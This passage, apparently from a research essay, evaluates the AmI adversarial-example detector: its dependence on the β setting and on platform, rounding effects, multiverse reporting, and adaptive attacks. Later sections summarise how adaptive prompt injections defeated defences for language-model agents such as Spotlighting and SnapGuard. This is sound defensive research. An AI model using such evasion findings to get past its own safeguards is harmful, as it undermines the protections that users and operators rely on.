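*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on such settings. The study applied seven attribution methods to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared each method's explanations under its default settings with those it gave after one setting was changed. Many explanations changed greatly. With LIME, a method that hides random groups of pixels and watches the prediction, changing only the random seed could give a different explanation of the same prediction. The accuracy of the explanations varied up to ten times more with some settings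 than with others.

Smoothing could also mislead. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of SmoothGrad copies, the explanations for an ordinary ResNet became more like those for a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

That second network gave much steadier explanations. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the photographs, the gradients of robust networks stayed far more similar than those of ordinary ones. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) likewise reports that adversarial training makes explanations more stable under noise. A defender could use a robust network to make a detector less sensitive, but the robust networks were less accurate. Bansal and colleagues' robust ResNet labelled 56.25% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 75.59% for the ordinary one.

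Bansal and colleagues did not test any detectors, and unstable explanations don't necessarily make a detection rate unstable. They found that the average accuracy of explanations over a dataset hardly reflected the changes in individual explanations. A detection rate is also an average over many images, so changes in one direction may cancel changes in the other. ML-LOO uses only the spread of the scores, which may stay the same if the scores move from one pixel to another. A detector that learns from explanations can also adjust to a setting if the operator uses the same setting for training and deployment.

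Some designs are also more exposed to the problem than others. Leave-one-out needs a replacement value but no random seed, and a plain gradient has no settings. AmI doesn't use any of these attribution methods, so its dependence on β comes from its own formula. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) studies similar sensitivity in methods that trace a prediction back to training examples rather than pixels.

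### Rounding differences between machines

The second possible source of trouble is the arithmetic. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

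A neural network adds up millions of products, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that the order depends partly on the hardware, for example on the size of the blocks into which a graphics card divides the work. Results may vary even on one machine. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Schlögl and colleagues traced such differences to auto-tuning, in which the framework times several versions of an operation just before running it and picks the fastest, which may not be the same one each time. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the same language model gives different scores on different systems, and uses the differences to identify the system.

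These differences are usually too small to matter. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) calls them harmless when the leading answer is well ahead, but they become visible when they change which answer leads. In a detector like AmI, which compares two answers, either one could change. Here is an invented example with scores for two people:

| Network | Anna | Ben | Answer |
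|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both machines | 12.4 | 9.1 | Anna |
| Altered, machine 1 | 8.00003 | 8.00001 | Anna |
| Altered, machine 2 | 8.00001 | 8.00002 | Ben |

Machine 1 accepts the photograph because both networks output "Anna". Machine 2 flags it, although no score differs between the machines by more than 0.00002.

If rounding moves each score by at most $\eta$, it can change the answer only when the gap between the top two scores is no larger than $2\eta$, which is 0.00004 in the example. If the gaps for a collection of photographs were spread evenly between 0 and 5, rounding could change the answer for at most about 8 photographs in a million. It could therefore flip an occasional result but would barely change a detection rate.

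Adversarial examples may be more vulnerable than this suggests. A C&W attack with its confidence setting at 0 searches for the smallest change that works, so its images tend to lie only just across the border between two classes, and a small deviation might push some of them back across it. But rounding probably doesn't explain everything in Ma and Ye's platform comparison, where AmI's altered network gave three different names for person 1997 on three platforms. If the photograph was the same each time, rounding could have caused this only if the three names were almost exactly tied.

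Gradients can exaggerate small differences. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that in such networks a gradient-based explanation stays constant within a region and jumps at its edge, while the prediction hardly changes. For example, two ReLU units can compute $|x|$, which has the same output at $x = 0.00001$ and $x = -0.00001$ but a gradient of 1 at the first and −1 at the second. A detector that examines gradients could therefore be more sensitive to rounding than the classifier it protects. This is only a possibility, because the known examples use changes chosen to disrupt the explanation, and rounding errors are much smaller and are not chosen to disrupt it.

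### Different weights and different pictures

Two platforms can also differ because they run different networks or give the network different versions of the picture, and these differences can be far larger than those from rounding. Caffe models usually take colours in the order blue, green, red, while PyTorch models usually take red, green, blue. If someone forgets to switch the order, a skin tone with the values 200, 120 and 90 turns blue, and two of its three values change by 110 on a scale of 255. Programs may also crop or resize a photograph differently. Even saving an adversarial image with whole-number pixel values can shift each value by up to 0.5, which could undo a very small attack.

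Converting a network from one framework to another can introduce errors. *Scalpel* (2025), which tests frameworks for use in cars, found that conversion sometimes mismatched a network's parameters, so the converted network gave inconsistent outputs or no valid number. In *Ekka* (2026), an analysis of 70 reported errors in software that runs language models, only about 19% came purely from numerical precision. The rest came from faults in the framework, the model's code or the low-level routines. People are more likely to report errors they notice, so this doesn't measure how common rounding differences are. But it suggests that rounding is usually not the cause when a difference between platforms is large enough to notice.

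An engineer can separate these causes with a simple comparison:

1. Prepare one photograph and feed exactly the same numbers to both copies of the network. If the scores agree to five or six digits, the weights are probably the same and only rounding remains.
2. If the scores differ in the first few digits, compare the layers one by one to find where the copies diverge.
3. If the scores agree for the prepared numbers but not for the original image file, the platforms prepare the image differently.

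Ma and Ye didn't report such a comparison. If their copies of VGG-Face differ, as they suspect, the cause is in the weights or the preparation and would affect almost any detector attached to those copies.

### How far the AmI finding generalises

The evidence that these detectors depend on their settings is fairly strong, if settings include the choice of training attacks. ML-LOO's fall from 98% to 21% is as large as any that Ma and Ye found, and it was reported in the paper that introduced the detector. But LID and Mahalanobis fell even further in the same test, so the use of explanations is probably not the cause. Researchers have mostly not tested whether baselines, seeds and smoothing also change detection rates.

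AmI is the only example of platform dependence here, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of images. We have reason to expect rounding to cause occasional disagreements between platforms and faulty conversion to cause larger ones, but this doesn't show that explanation-based detectors are generally platform-dependent.

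## Would a multiverse report have exposed the dependence?

Suppose that in 2018 the conference had required a multiverse report for every new defence, and that Tao and colleagues had written one for AmI. It would have exposed the dependence on β and the platform only if four things were true:

1. β and the platform were on the list of choices to vary.
2. The results varied widely across the combinations.
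3. Readers drew the right conclusion from the variation.
4. The authors could afford all the runs and reported them in full.

### What would have been on the list

Whether β belongs on the list depends on what the paper claims. An operator who installs AmI with β = 60 wants to know how well that detector works. The detection rate at β = 8 would be of little use to them, because that would be a different detector. But for someone who wants to know whether strengthening the neurons for eyes and noses is a good way to catch attacks, β = 60 is just one way to carry out the idea, and a result that held only near 60 would be weak evidence for it.

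Tao and colleagues mostly make the broader claim. They present AmI as a technique, and they changed the witnesses to show that it doesn't depend on a particular set. By the same reasoning, a multiverse report should also vary β.

They could also have made a narrower claim, about the technique together with their way of choosing its settings. They picked β and ε using 100 harmless photographs, so the defensible values of β would be those they might have picked using another 100. That range could be wide, because a detector that flags 10 photographs out of 100 could have a true false positive rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. But the procedure would have ruled out any β at which AmI flagged most harmless photographs, as it may at β = 5.

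The platform belongs on the list whatever the paper claims. Operating systems and frameworks should all carry out the same calculation, so they are about as close to equivalent options as one can find. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, either something is broken or the two platforms are not running the same detector.

| Role of the choice | Examples in AmI | When to vary it | What a large difference would mean |
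|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the detector | α, β, ε, the witnesses, the amount trimmed from each grid | When the claim is about the method | The method needs particular settings |
| Part of the test | Attack, target name, sample of photographs | Always | The detector copes better with some inputs than with others |
| Should make no difference | Operating system, framework, library versions, hardware | Always | There is a fault or an undisclosed difference |

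An attack's results also often depend on the code used to run it, though they shouldn't. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise tests of 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from any of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, APGD, a refined version of PGD, scored 90.9% with one software library's code and 26% with another's. They say such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts. Tao and colleagues took their patch code from an earlier paper that three of them had co-written, the C&W code from Carlini and Wagner, and the FGSM and BIM code from a public library. They wrote the glasses attack themselves because its inventors hadn't supplied any code. Few people would have thought to list the attack's code as a choice.

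The choices that they did vary were the ones that people were asking about. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer suggested adding or removing facial features, and the final paper has an experiment that removes them one at a time. Nobody asked about β. It is also easy to overlook in the code. As *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* shows, one line calculates how much to multiply each witness:

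$$2.15 - e^{-x/60}.$$

In this line, ε is absorbed into the number 2.15 and β appears only as 60, so anyone who compiled the list by looking for named settings here would have missed both.

The platform was even less likely to be on the list. *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms* (2018) appeared at about the same time as the AmI paper. It compared trained networks after conversion between TensorFlow, Theano and Torch, and found identical predictions on the test data. A careful researcher could have read this and decided not to include a second framework.

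Later evidence was less reassuring, and it gives anyone drawing up the list today much better reason to include the platform. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, found that differences in how frameworks compute could noticeably lower a network's accuracy, and that networks trained in different frameworks differed in how well they resisted adversarial examples. More recently, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) described a 2025 competition between programs that try to prove a network robust, in which the same check could give different results on different hardware.

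### A grid of 504 specifications

A concrete grid shows what the report might have contained. Ma and Ye used seven values of β in their experiments: 5, 8, 12, 14, 16.5, 19 and 60. Combining these with two frameworks (Caffe and PyTorch), three operating systems (Windows, Linux and macOS) and the original paper's twelve attack settings gives

$$7 \times 2 \times 3 \times 12 = 504$$

specifications. Some may be impossible to run. If Caffe didn't work on one of the operating systems, for instance, 84 would drop out and 420 would remain.

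This grid benefits from hindsight, because Ma and Ye found most of these values of β by searching for ones that matched the published results. In 2018, someone who had to vary β might have halved and doubled it, testing 30, 60 and 120. Those values would have looked reasonable, but they are far from the ones that mattered. For a witness whose activation is five standard deviations above the minimum, AmI multiplies the activation by 1.30 at β = 30, 1.23 at β = 60 and 1.19 at β = 120, compared with 1.61 at β = 8.

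The two groups have published 24 detection rates that fit in the grid, so at least 480 of the 504 cells are empty. All 24 come from Caffe. The table gives them as percentages, with a question mark for each unknown result. Where a cell has two numbers, the left is from Tao and colleagues and the right is from Ma and Ye.

| Test | β = 5 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16.5 | 19 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
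| Patch, first name | ? | 97 | ? | ? | ? | ? | 97 / 19 |
| Patch, next name | ? | 98 | ? | ? | ? | ? | 98 / 40 |
| Glasses, first name | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 85 | 85 / 36 |
| Glasses, next name | ? | ? | ? | ? | 85 | ? | 85 / 44 |
| FGSM | ? | ? | 91 | ? | ? | ? | 91 / 66 |
| BIM | ? | ? | ? | 90 | ? | ? | 90 / 61 |
| Six C&W tests | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 91 to 100 / ? |
| **False positive rate** | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 9.9 / ? |

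A complete report would also need 42 false positive rates, one for each combination of β, framework and operating system. The only one available is the original 9.9%. The PyTorch results cover only a few individual images.

With so few results, one can draw only a rough specification curve. Here the 24 detection rates are in order from left to right, grouped into three bands, and each cell gives the number of results in that band:

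| Choices behind the result | 19% to 66% | 85% to 91% | 95% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 60, run by Ma and Ye | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 60, run by Tao and colleagues | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| β from 8 to 19, run by Ma and Ye | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Results for β = 60 appear at both ends of the curve. One group produced all the low ones and the other produced all the high ones, so some difference between the groups that isn't in the list of choices must have had a large effect. A multiverse analysis by a single team can't reveal such a difference, because the same people run every specification on their own copy of the detector.

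### How much the results would have varied

In the detector that Ma and Ye ran, detection of the first-name patch attack rose from 19% at β = 60 to 97% at β = 8. A specification curve that included both values would have been steep.

Tao and colleagues might have got a much flatter curve. Their detector caught 94% of adversarial examples on average at β = 60, so a lower β could have raised the average by at most 6 percentage points, and the result of any single test by at most 15. A higher β would have weakened the strengthening step, but it probably wouldn't have reduced detection much, because the detector averaged 89% with no strengthening at all. The false positive rate could have changed far more, since it was only 9.9% at β = 60. If the published figures are right, a multiverse report in 2018 could have shown stable detection rates and a false positive rate that climbed steeply as β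 fell.

Experiments on other networks suggest that results should hardly vary with the platform unless something is wrong. In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) ran three image-recognition networks on 5,500 photographs and compared the labels one by one. They used four devices, from a mobile chip to a server, and three levels of compiler optimisation, which controls how much software rearranges the calculations to save time. Neither the device nor the optimisation level changed any labels.

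Of 36 attempts to convert the networks between frameworks, however, 10 crashed and another 10 produced a network that disagreed with the original on more than 35% of the photographs, and on 83% in the worst case. Louloudakis and colleagues investigated a milder case, in which the labels differed for 4% of the photographs, and found that the conversion tool had changed the network's weights by an average of only 0.0003. When they restored the original weights, all the disagreements disappeared.

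Rounding has a much smaller effect. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested networks that classify the points of a graph. They compared runs in which the graphics card always added numbers in the same order with runs in which the order could vary, using unaltered inputs and 20 combinations of attack and attack strength. Average accuracy was the same in all 21 comparisons, even though they ran the variable version 10,000 times and counted an input as wrong if any run got it wrong.

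They then gave an attacker control over other calculations on the same card, which can disturb the order of the additions. They report a maximum accuracy loss of 4.6%, although the averages in their table fall by no more than 13 correct answers out of 500. They conclude that testing on one graphics-card configuration isn't enough, which is fair for inputs near the border between two classes. But an effect this small can't explain a drop from 97% to 19%.

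The evidence that AmI varies with the platform is also weaker than the 2025 paper suggests. That paper lists four Caffe results under Linux, but *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* lists the same four, in the same order and with the same predictions, as output from a Windows machine at β = 60. Either the team repeated the test on Linux and got identical answers, or one of the labels is wrong. If the Windows label is correct, the team ran both frameworks on the same operating system, so the operating system can't explain why the frameworks gave different answers. A multiverse report would have helped here because it must include the full specification behind every result.

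However, a report that gives only detection rates could miss a platform fault. Two machines might each catch 94 of 100 adversarial examples but miss a different six. In the conversion that changed 4% of the labels, the two networks disagreed on every photograph of one dog breed. If both machines received the same photographs, sampling error can't explain a gap between their detection rates. Readers would probably still dismiss a small gap as chance, because with 100 photographs the sampling error for a 94% detection rate is about 2.4 percentage points. Researchers should therefore compare platforms photograph by photograph.

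### What readers would have made of it

A specification curve of detection rates alone would make a low β look best. Tao and colleagues made a similar mistake when they called AmI robust to the choice of witnesses even though its false positive rate varied widely, and readers of a much larger report could easily do the same.

Plotting the two error rates against each other would make β easier to interpret. For a photograph $x$, let $b(x)$ be the largest β at which AmI's two networks disagree. Suppose that once they disagree, they continue to do so at every smaller β. AmI then flags the photograph whenever $\beta \le b(x)$, so $b(x)$ works as a suspicion score and β as the threshold. The detection rate $D$ and the false positive rate $F$ are

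$$D(\beta) = P\big(b(x) \ge \beta \mid x \text{ adversarial}\big), \qquad F(\beta) = P\big(b(x) \ge \beta \mid x \text{ harmless}\big).$$

Both rise as β falls. As an invented example, take five adversarial photographs with scores of 100, 70, 40, 20 and 9, and five harmless ones with scores of 65, 15, 10, 7 and 6:

| β | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 60% |
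| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The complete table shows that the detector flags everything at β = 5, but someone who saw only the detection rates would choose β = 8 or β = 5.

The assumption may fail for some photographs, since extra strengthening could return the altered network to the original answer. But the little evidence available supports the assumption. In the 2023 experiments, AmI missed four images at β = 60 and flagged all four at β = 5.

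If β is roughly a threshold, it is normal for the detection rate to vary with β, as it does for every detector with an adjustable threshold. Reporting one value of β without its false positive rate would be a defect, and so would choosing a different value for each attack. A wide specification curve could therefore mislead readers into calling AmI fragile because its detection rate ranged from 19% to 97%, although a good detector can cover the same range as its threshold changes. The median detection rate over all values of β would mean very little for the same reason. An ROC curve for each attack would be more useful.

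Platform differences are easier to interpret. Nobody would choose an operating system to trade missed attacks against false alarms, so a large gap between results on two machines would probably have led readers to suspect a fault.

### The cost of the runs and the willingness to report them

The analysis would have required little computation. The original tests used 1,200 adversarial photographs and about 343 harmless ones. On each platform, the original network would process these 1,543 photographs once and the altered network would process them seven times, once for each β. That makes 8 × 1,543 = 12,344 passes through a network, or about 74,000 for all six platforms, which would take less than 21 hours at one second per pass. Changing β means editing one number. The estimate assumes that every specification uses the same adversarial photographs, as in the original tests. Making new ones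 for each configuration would require much more computation.

Testing across platforms would have taken more of people's time. AmI was first available only for Caffe, and Tao and colleagues' instructions describe the PyTorch version as an update. They would have had to rewrite the detector for a second framework before testing it there.

Whether the defence's designers would have reported everything depends on what they knew. If they hadn't noticed that β mattered, a requirement to vary it would have led them to check. But Ma and Ye allege that the designers tuned β to get the published results. If so, they already knew it mattered, and could have met the requirement by choosing values that hid its effect. For an activation five standard deviations above the minimum, raising β from 50 to 70 changes the multiplier only from about 1.25 to 1.22. A report on that range would have looked thorough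 but revealed almost nothing about how the results depend on β.

Ignorance seems the more likely explanation, though the evidence is indirect. Tao and colleagues reported false positive rates that doubled or tripled when they changed the witnesses, which doesn't suggest a habit of hiding unflattering numbers. They also released their code and attack images, which let anyone check their results, so secretly using a different β for each attack would have been a considerable risk.

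### Cheaper checks

Several smaller experiments might have found the same problems. The table counts the detection rates that each would require, using all twelve attack settings.

| Check | Detection rates | Would it show the effect of β? | Would it show the effect of the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group runs the released code once, at the stated settings | 12 | No, but it could show that the published results don't recur | No, for the same reason |
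| Sweep of β on one platform | 84 | Yes, if it includes low values and false positive rates | No |
| Second platform, β = 60 on both | 24 | No | Yes, for those two platforms |
| Sweep of β on one platform, plus β = 60 on the other five | 144 | Yes | Yes, at β = 60 |
| Full grid | 504 | Yes | Yes, at every β |

Of these, only the full grid could show whether β matters more on some platforms than on others. That would help someone track down a fault, but it isn't needed to detect one.

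An even smaller test could have caught part of the platform problem. A researcher could run the original face recogniser, without AmI, on two platforms using the same harmless photographs. If the two copies gave different names for more than the occasional photograph, any comparison of detectors built on them would be unreliable. The test takes 686 passes for 343 photographs.

A multiverse report would probably have exposed the dependence on β, provided that it included values well below 60 and gave both error rates. A sweep of β on one machine would have done the same with a sixth as many detection rates. If the published figures are right, the main finding would have been how quickly false alarms increase.

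A multiverse report in 2018 would probably not have exposed the dependence on platform, because hardly anyone would have thought to vary the platform. If a report had varied it, a large difference would have been easy to see, but a single run on a second machine would also have shown it. How much the results depended on the platform remains uncertain.

Another group found the largest discrepancy, between 97% and 19% at the same β, only when it ran the published configuration. Carlini ran the released code in early 2019 but tested it with a new attack. Running the code on the released patch images as well might have revealed the discrepancy more than four years earlier.

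## Why an adaptive attacker breaks the analogy

A multiverse report covers choices that were listed before any analysis was run. This suits psychology, where questionnaire answers stay the same whichever analysis a researcher runs. But an attacker can study a defence once it is in use and then make an input that nobody thought to list.

### A median over a list, a minimum over attacks

Researchers usually sum up a specification curve with a number taken over the whole list of specifications $\Sigma^*$, such as the median of the estimates $T_\sigma(y)$:

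$$\operatorname*{median}_{\sigma\in\Sigma^*}\; T_\sigma(y).$$

A security claim has a different form. Let $D(c,a)$ be the detection rate of a detector with configuration $c$ against attack $a$, and let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. Anyone who calls the detector secure is claiming that

$$R(c)=\min_{a\in A} D(c,a)$$

is high. This is the usual view in the field. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that the metric that matters is how a defence holds up against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, call robustness to the strongest attack the only metric that matters for security.

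$\Sigma^*$ is finite, and the researchers can fix it before they see any results. Nobody can list everything in $A$, because it includes every attack within the threat model's limits, such as a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, even attacks that people invent after studying the detector. The attacker chooses $a$ after learning $c$, and the worst attack on one configuration may be harmless to another, so each configuration needs its own minimum over $A$.

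Researchers who test a list $L$ of attacks learn only that

$$R(c)\le \min_{a\in L} D(c,a).$$

Adding attacks to the list can lower the minimum detection rate but never raise it. The false positive rate also matters, because a detector that flags every input has a minimum detection rate of 100%.

Tao and colleagues reported twelve detection rates for AmI, from 85% to 100%. Suppose someone adds a thirteenth attack that AmI never detects:

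| | Twelve published attacks | With a thirteenth at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 96% | 95% |
| Mean | 94% | 87% |
| Minimum | 85% | 0% |

The median would still be 85% if the list held eleven undetected attacks alongside the original twelve. This stability is useful for a set of specifications, because a few of them may be faulty. But an attacker needs only one attack that works and can use it every time, so that attack's share of the list doesn't matter.

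A specification curve would show the thirteenth attack plainly at its far left, so replacing the median with the minimum is easy. Thinking of the attack is harder, and somebody has to do that before it can appear on the curve.

The order in which the two sides choose also matters. In this invented example, a detector has two settings and faces two attacks:

| | Detection of attack 1 | Detection of attack 2 | Minimum |
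|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Setting 2 | 10% | 90% | 10% |

A defender who sees the attack first can always choose the setting that detects 90%. If the attacker chooses second, detection is 10% whatever the defender does. In general,

$$\max_c \min_a D(c,a)\;\le\;\min_a \max_c D(c,a).$$

Ma and Ye got detection rates of 85% to 98% when they chose a separate β for each attack. Choosing β this way requires knowing the attack first, but an operator has to set β before the attack arrives.

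### Catching 97% of attempts

High detection of single attempts is compatible with certain failure in the end. Carlini needed a median of 25 attempts to get an image past AmI. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success, then

$$(1-p)^{25}=\tfrac12,\qquad p=1-2^{-1/25}\approx 0.027.$$

On these assumptions AmI caught about 97% of the attempts. Tao and colleagues reported similar detection rates, 97% or 100% depending on the target, for the C&W attack that, like Carlini's, limits how much any one pixel can change. The two papers may therefore nearly agree on how often AmI catches a single image, although Tao and colleagues call the detector highly effective and Carlini calls it completely ineffective.

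The chance that at least one attempt gets through rises quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 250 | 99.9% |

The attempts were probably not equally likely to succeed, since some photographs and target names must be harder than others. An operator could lock people out after five failures, which would leave the attacker a 13% chance of success. But Tao and colleagues had published their detector, so an attacker could run a copy on their own computer, retry there, and submit only the image that worked.

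Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured a similar effect on agents built from language models. Their attacks included prompt injections, which are text written to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker saw the agent's earlier answers and could change its approach. In the first round, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.9% to 16.8% over 15 rounds. However, if each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed 14% of the time, so the number of tries alone may explain much of the increase.

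### Was the attack on AmI adaptive?

Carlini made the images using only the original face recogniser and described the attack as oblivious to the defence. One could therefore object that AmI was broken without an adaptive attacker, that a fixed list with one more oblivious attack would have exposed its weakness, and that the distinction between a list and an attacker did not matter in this case.

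An attacker who retries until the detector passes an image is using the detector's answers. Carlini and Wagner define their weakest attacker, the one with zero knowledge, as someone who doesn't know that a detector is in place. Such an attacker would stop at the first image that fooled the face recogniser. Carlini's attack made each image without taking the detector into account, but it typically went on for another two dozen images because the detector kept rejecting them.

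An attacker can succeed by retrying, even without altering the input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence with so much randomness that it misclassified ordinary test images 5% to 10% of the time. Anyone could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

The objection is still partly right. Retrying requires no knowledge of witnesses or of β, and it could be used against any detector that gives a yes or a no. Researchers could include it in a fixed list of attacks, as long as they ran each attack afresh against every configuration instead of reusing saved images. AmI would then have failed in 2018. But a fixed list can include only known procedures, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded from thirteen defences that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them.

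### Testing old images again

Re-testing finished images is much easier than attacking again, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose a detector has two settings, A and B, that are equally weak. Each catches 97% of altered images, and whether an image passes A has nothing to do with whether it passes B. With 1,000 images the results would be roughly:

| | Passes B | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes A** | 1 | 29 |
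| **Caught by A** | 29 | 941 |

A researcher attacks setting A, keeps the 30 images that pass, and re-tests them with setting B. Setting B flags 29 of the 30, so the detection rate seems to jump from 0% to 97%. If the researcher had started with the 30 images that pass B, switching to A would have produced the same jump, so each setting appears to fix the other's failures.

Ma and Ye's comparison of β = 60 with β = 5 has this form, because the three images they re-tested at β = 5 were the ones that had passed at β = 60. They didn't attack β = 5 with Carlini's method of retrying until an image passed.

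Their wider count does give some evidence about β = 5. None of the 1,320 images that fooled the original network in that run passed. If the images were independent, the true chance of passing could still be as high as about 0.23% per attempt (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With that chance, an attacker who kept trying would have an even chance of succeeding within about 300 attempts. The chance may also be much lower, or zero, because AmI flagged nearly everything at β = 5, which would also make it hard for legitimate users to get through.

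The platform comparison also starts from selected images. AmI missed all four of the Caffe images. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* uses the same four results to illustrate the 0% detection rate in Carlini's attack, which the team reproduced at β = 60 after making 6,705 images. The team almost certainly kept these four because AmI had missed them. In Ma and Ye's later count, AmI missed only 3 of 13 adversarial examples at β = 60, and at that rate it would miss four unselected images in a row about 0.3% of the time.

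The 0% for Caffe was therefore automatic. The rate on another platform could only be the same or higher, so the 50% on the Mac is no reason to think that AmI is safer in PyTorch. A fair comparison would require a new attack on each platform. At the least, someone should also select images that pass on the Mac and re-test them with Caffe.

If the photographs were the same, AmI gave different answers to two of them in Caffe and in PyTorch on a Mac, and the choice of images can't explain that difference. The table is still some evidence that the platform can matter, but it doesn't show which platform is weaker or by how much.

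### What a permutation test would have to shuffle

Simonsohn and colleagues could shuffle the hurricanes' names because the storms might, by chance, have had different ones. A detector's results contain nothing quite equivalent to those names.

One could shuffle the labels "adversarial" and "harmless" among the test photographs. In the published results, AmI flagged 1,127 of 1,200 adversarial examples and about 34 of 343 harmless photographs, or 75% of all the photographs. After shuffling, it would flag around 75% of each group. Almost no shuffle would produce a gap as large as 94% against 10%, so the p-value would be tiny. This would show that AmI distinguishes these two groups of photographs, but not whether an attacker could make an adversarial example that passes as harmless.

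Shuffling the attacks doesn't give a valid p-value either. A p-value is a probability, so it requires some account of how chance produces the data. Attackers choose the attacks that work rather than drawing them at random from a known collection.

A permutation test can still be useful for choices that don't respond to the defence. Suppose two platforms disagree on 12 of 100 photographs, and the first platform flags the photograph in 11 of those 12 cases. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the first platform is probably stricter on photographs of this kind.

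Showing that $R(c)$ is high requires a proof that covers every attack in $A$, and such proofs exist for some defences. A proof gives a lower limit on the minimum, while each attempted attack gives an upper limit. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), randomised smoothing, one family of these defences, typically guarantees robustness only against changes too small for people to see, and needs a lot of computation.

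### How defences have fared

The difference between a fixed list and an adaptive attacker matters because researchers have repeatedly found since 2017 that the two don't usually give similar results.

That year, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than people had believed, even against a strong attack that took no account of them. Others looked excellent until someone attacked them directly. One detected 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but none when the attacker took it into account, and the direct attack had to change the images only about 10% more. *Laundering AI Authority* describes a later study, in which researchers found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference merely made attacks hard to compute, and circumvented all seven.

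By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by their own authors. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen they studied. The original evaluations had often missed the weaknesses because they reused attacks designed for earlier defences. Passing a test against an adaptive attack therefore does not guarantee that a defence is robust, because the attack may have been adapted to a different defence.

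The pattern has continued with *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which concerns an image classifier that combines several views of the same picture. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models, including Spotlighting, which marks the parts of a text the model should trust. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which more than half of the adaptive attacks succeeded against each of eight defences.

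Two papers from November 2026 deal with agents that look at web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) includes tests of two cheap ways to clean an image before the agent sees it, JPEG compression and added noise. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) covers SnapGuard and other defences on two agents. The table gives results from before and after someone adapted the attack to the defence:

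| Defence | What the figures measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples | Attacks detected | 98.5% | 0% |
| Detector that adds noise and watches the scores | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack | 72% | 11% |
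| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy under attack | 48% | 14% |
| JPEG compression | Accuracy under attack | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | Accuracy under attack | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Spotlighting | Attacks that succeed | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| SnapGuard, first agent | Attacks that succeed | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, second agent | Attacks that succeed | 24.3% | 78.3% |

The second and third defences are among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied. The rows aren't strictly comparable because some of the "before" figures come from a defence's own authors, who may already have tried to adapt an attack, and others come from the people who later tested it.

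Adapting an attack doesn't always make it much more successful. DeAction, another defence for web agents, let through 70.4% of ordinary attacks on one agent and 74.1% of adaptive ones, so it was already weak against ordinary attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares ordinary and adaptive versions of three attacks against each of eight defences on Google's Gemini 2.0. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. An attacker can use whichever version works better, so the minimum should include both.

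Even when every attack on the list is adaptive, the results give only an upper limit on security. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against a defence called DataFilter, while a new attack with the same budget succeeded 33.4% of the time. Reporting the worst result from the earlier four would have made DataFilter look almost six times as strong as it did against the new attack.

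### Agreement among similar attacks

A defence can also give steady results across a list because the attacks on the list resemble one another. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network to check a classifier's answers, and attacked the pair directly in four ways. On CIFAR-10 these shares of the attack images got past the check:

| Attack | Limit on the change | Images that got past |
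|---|---|---|
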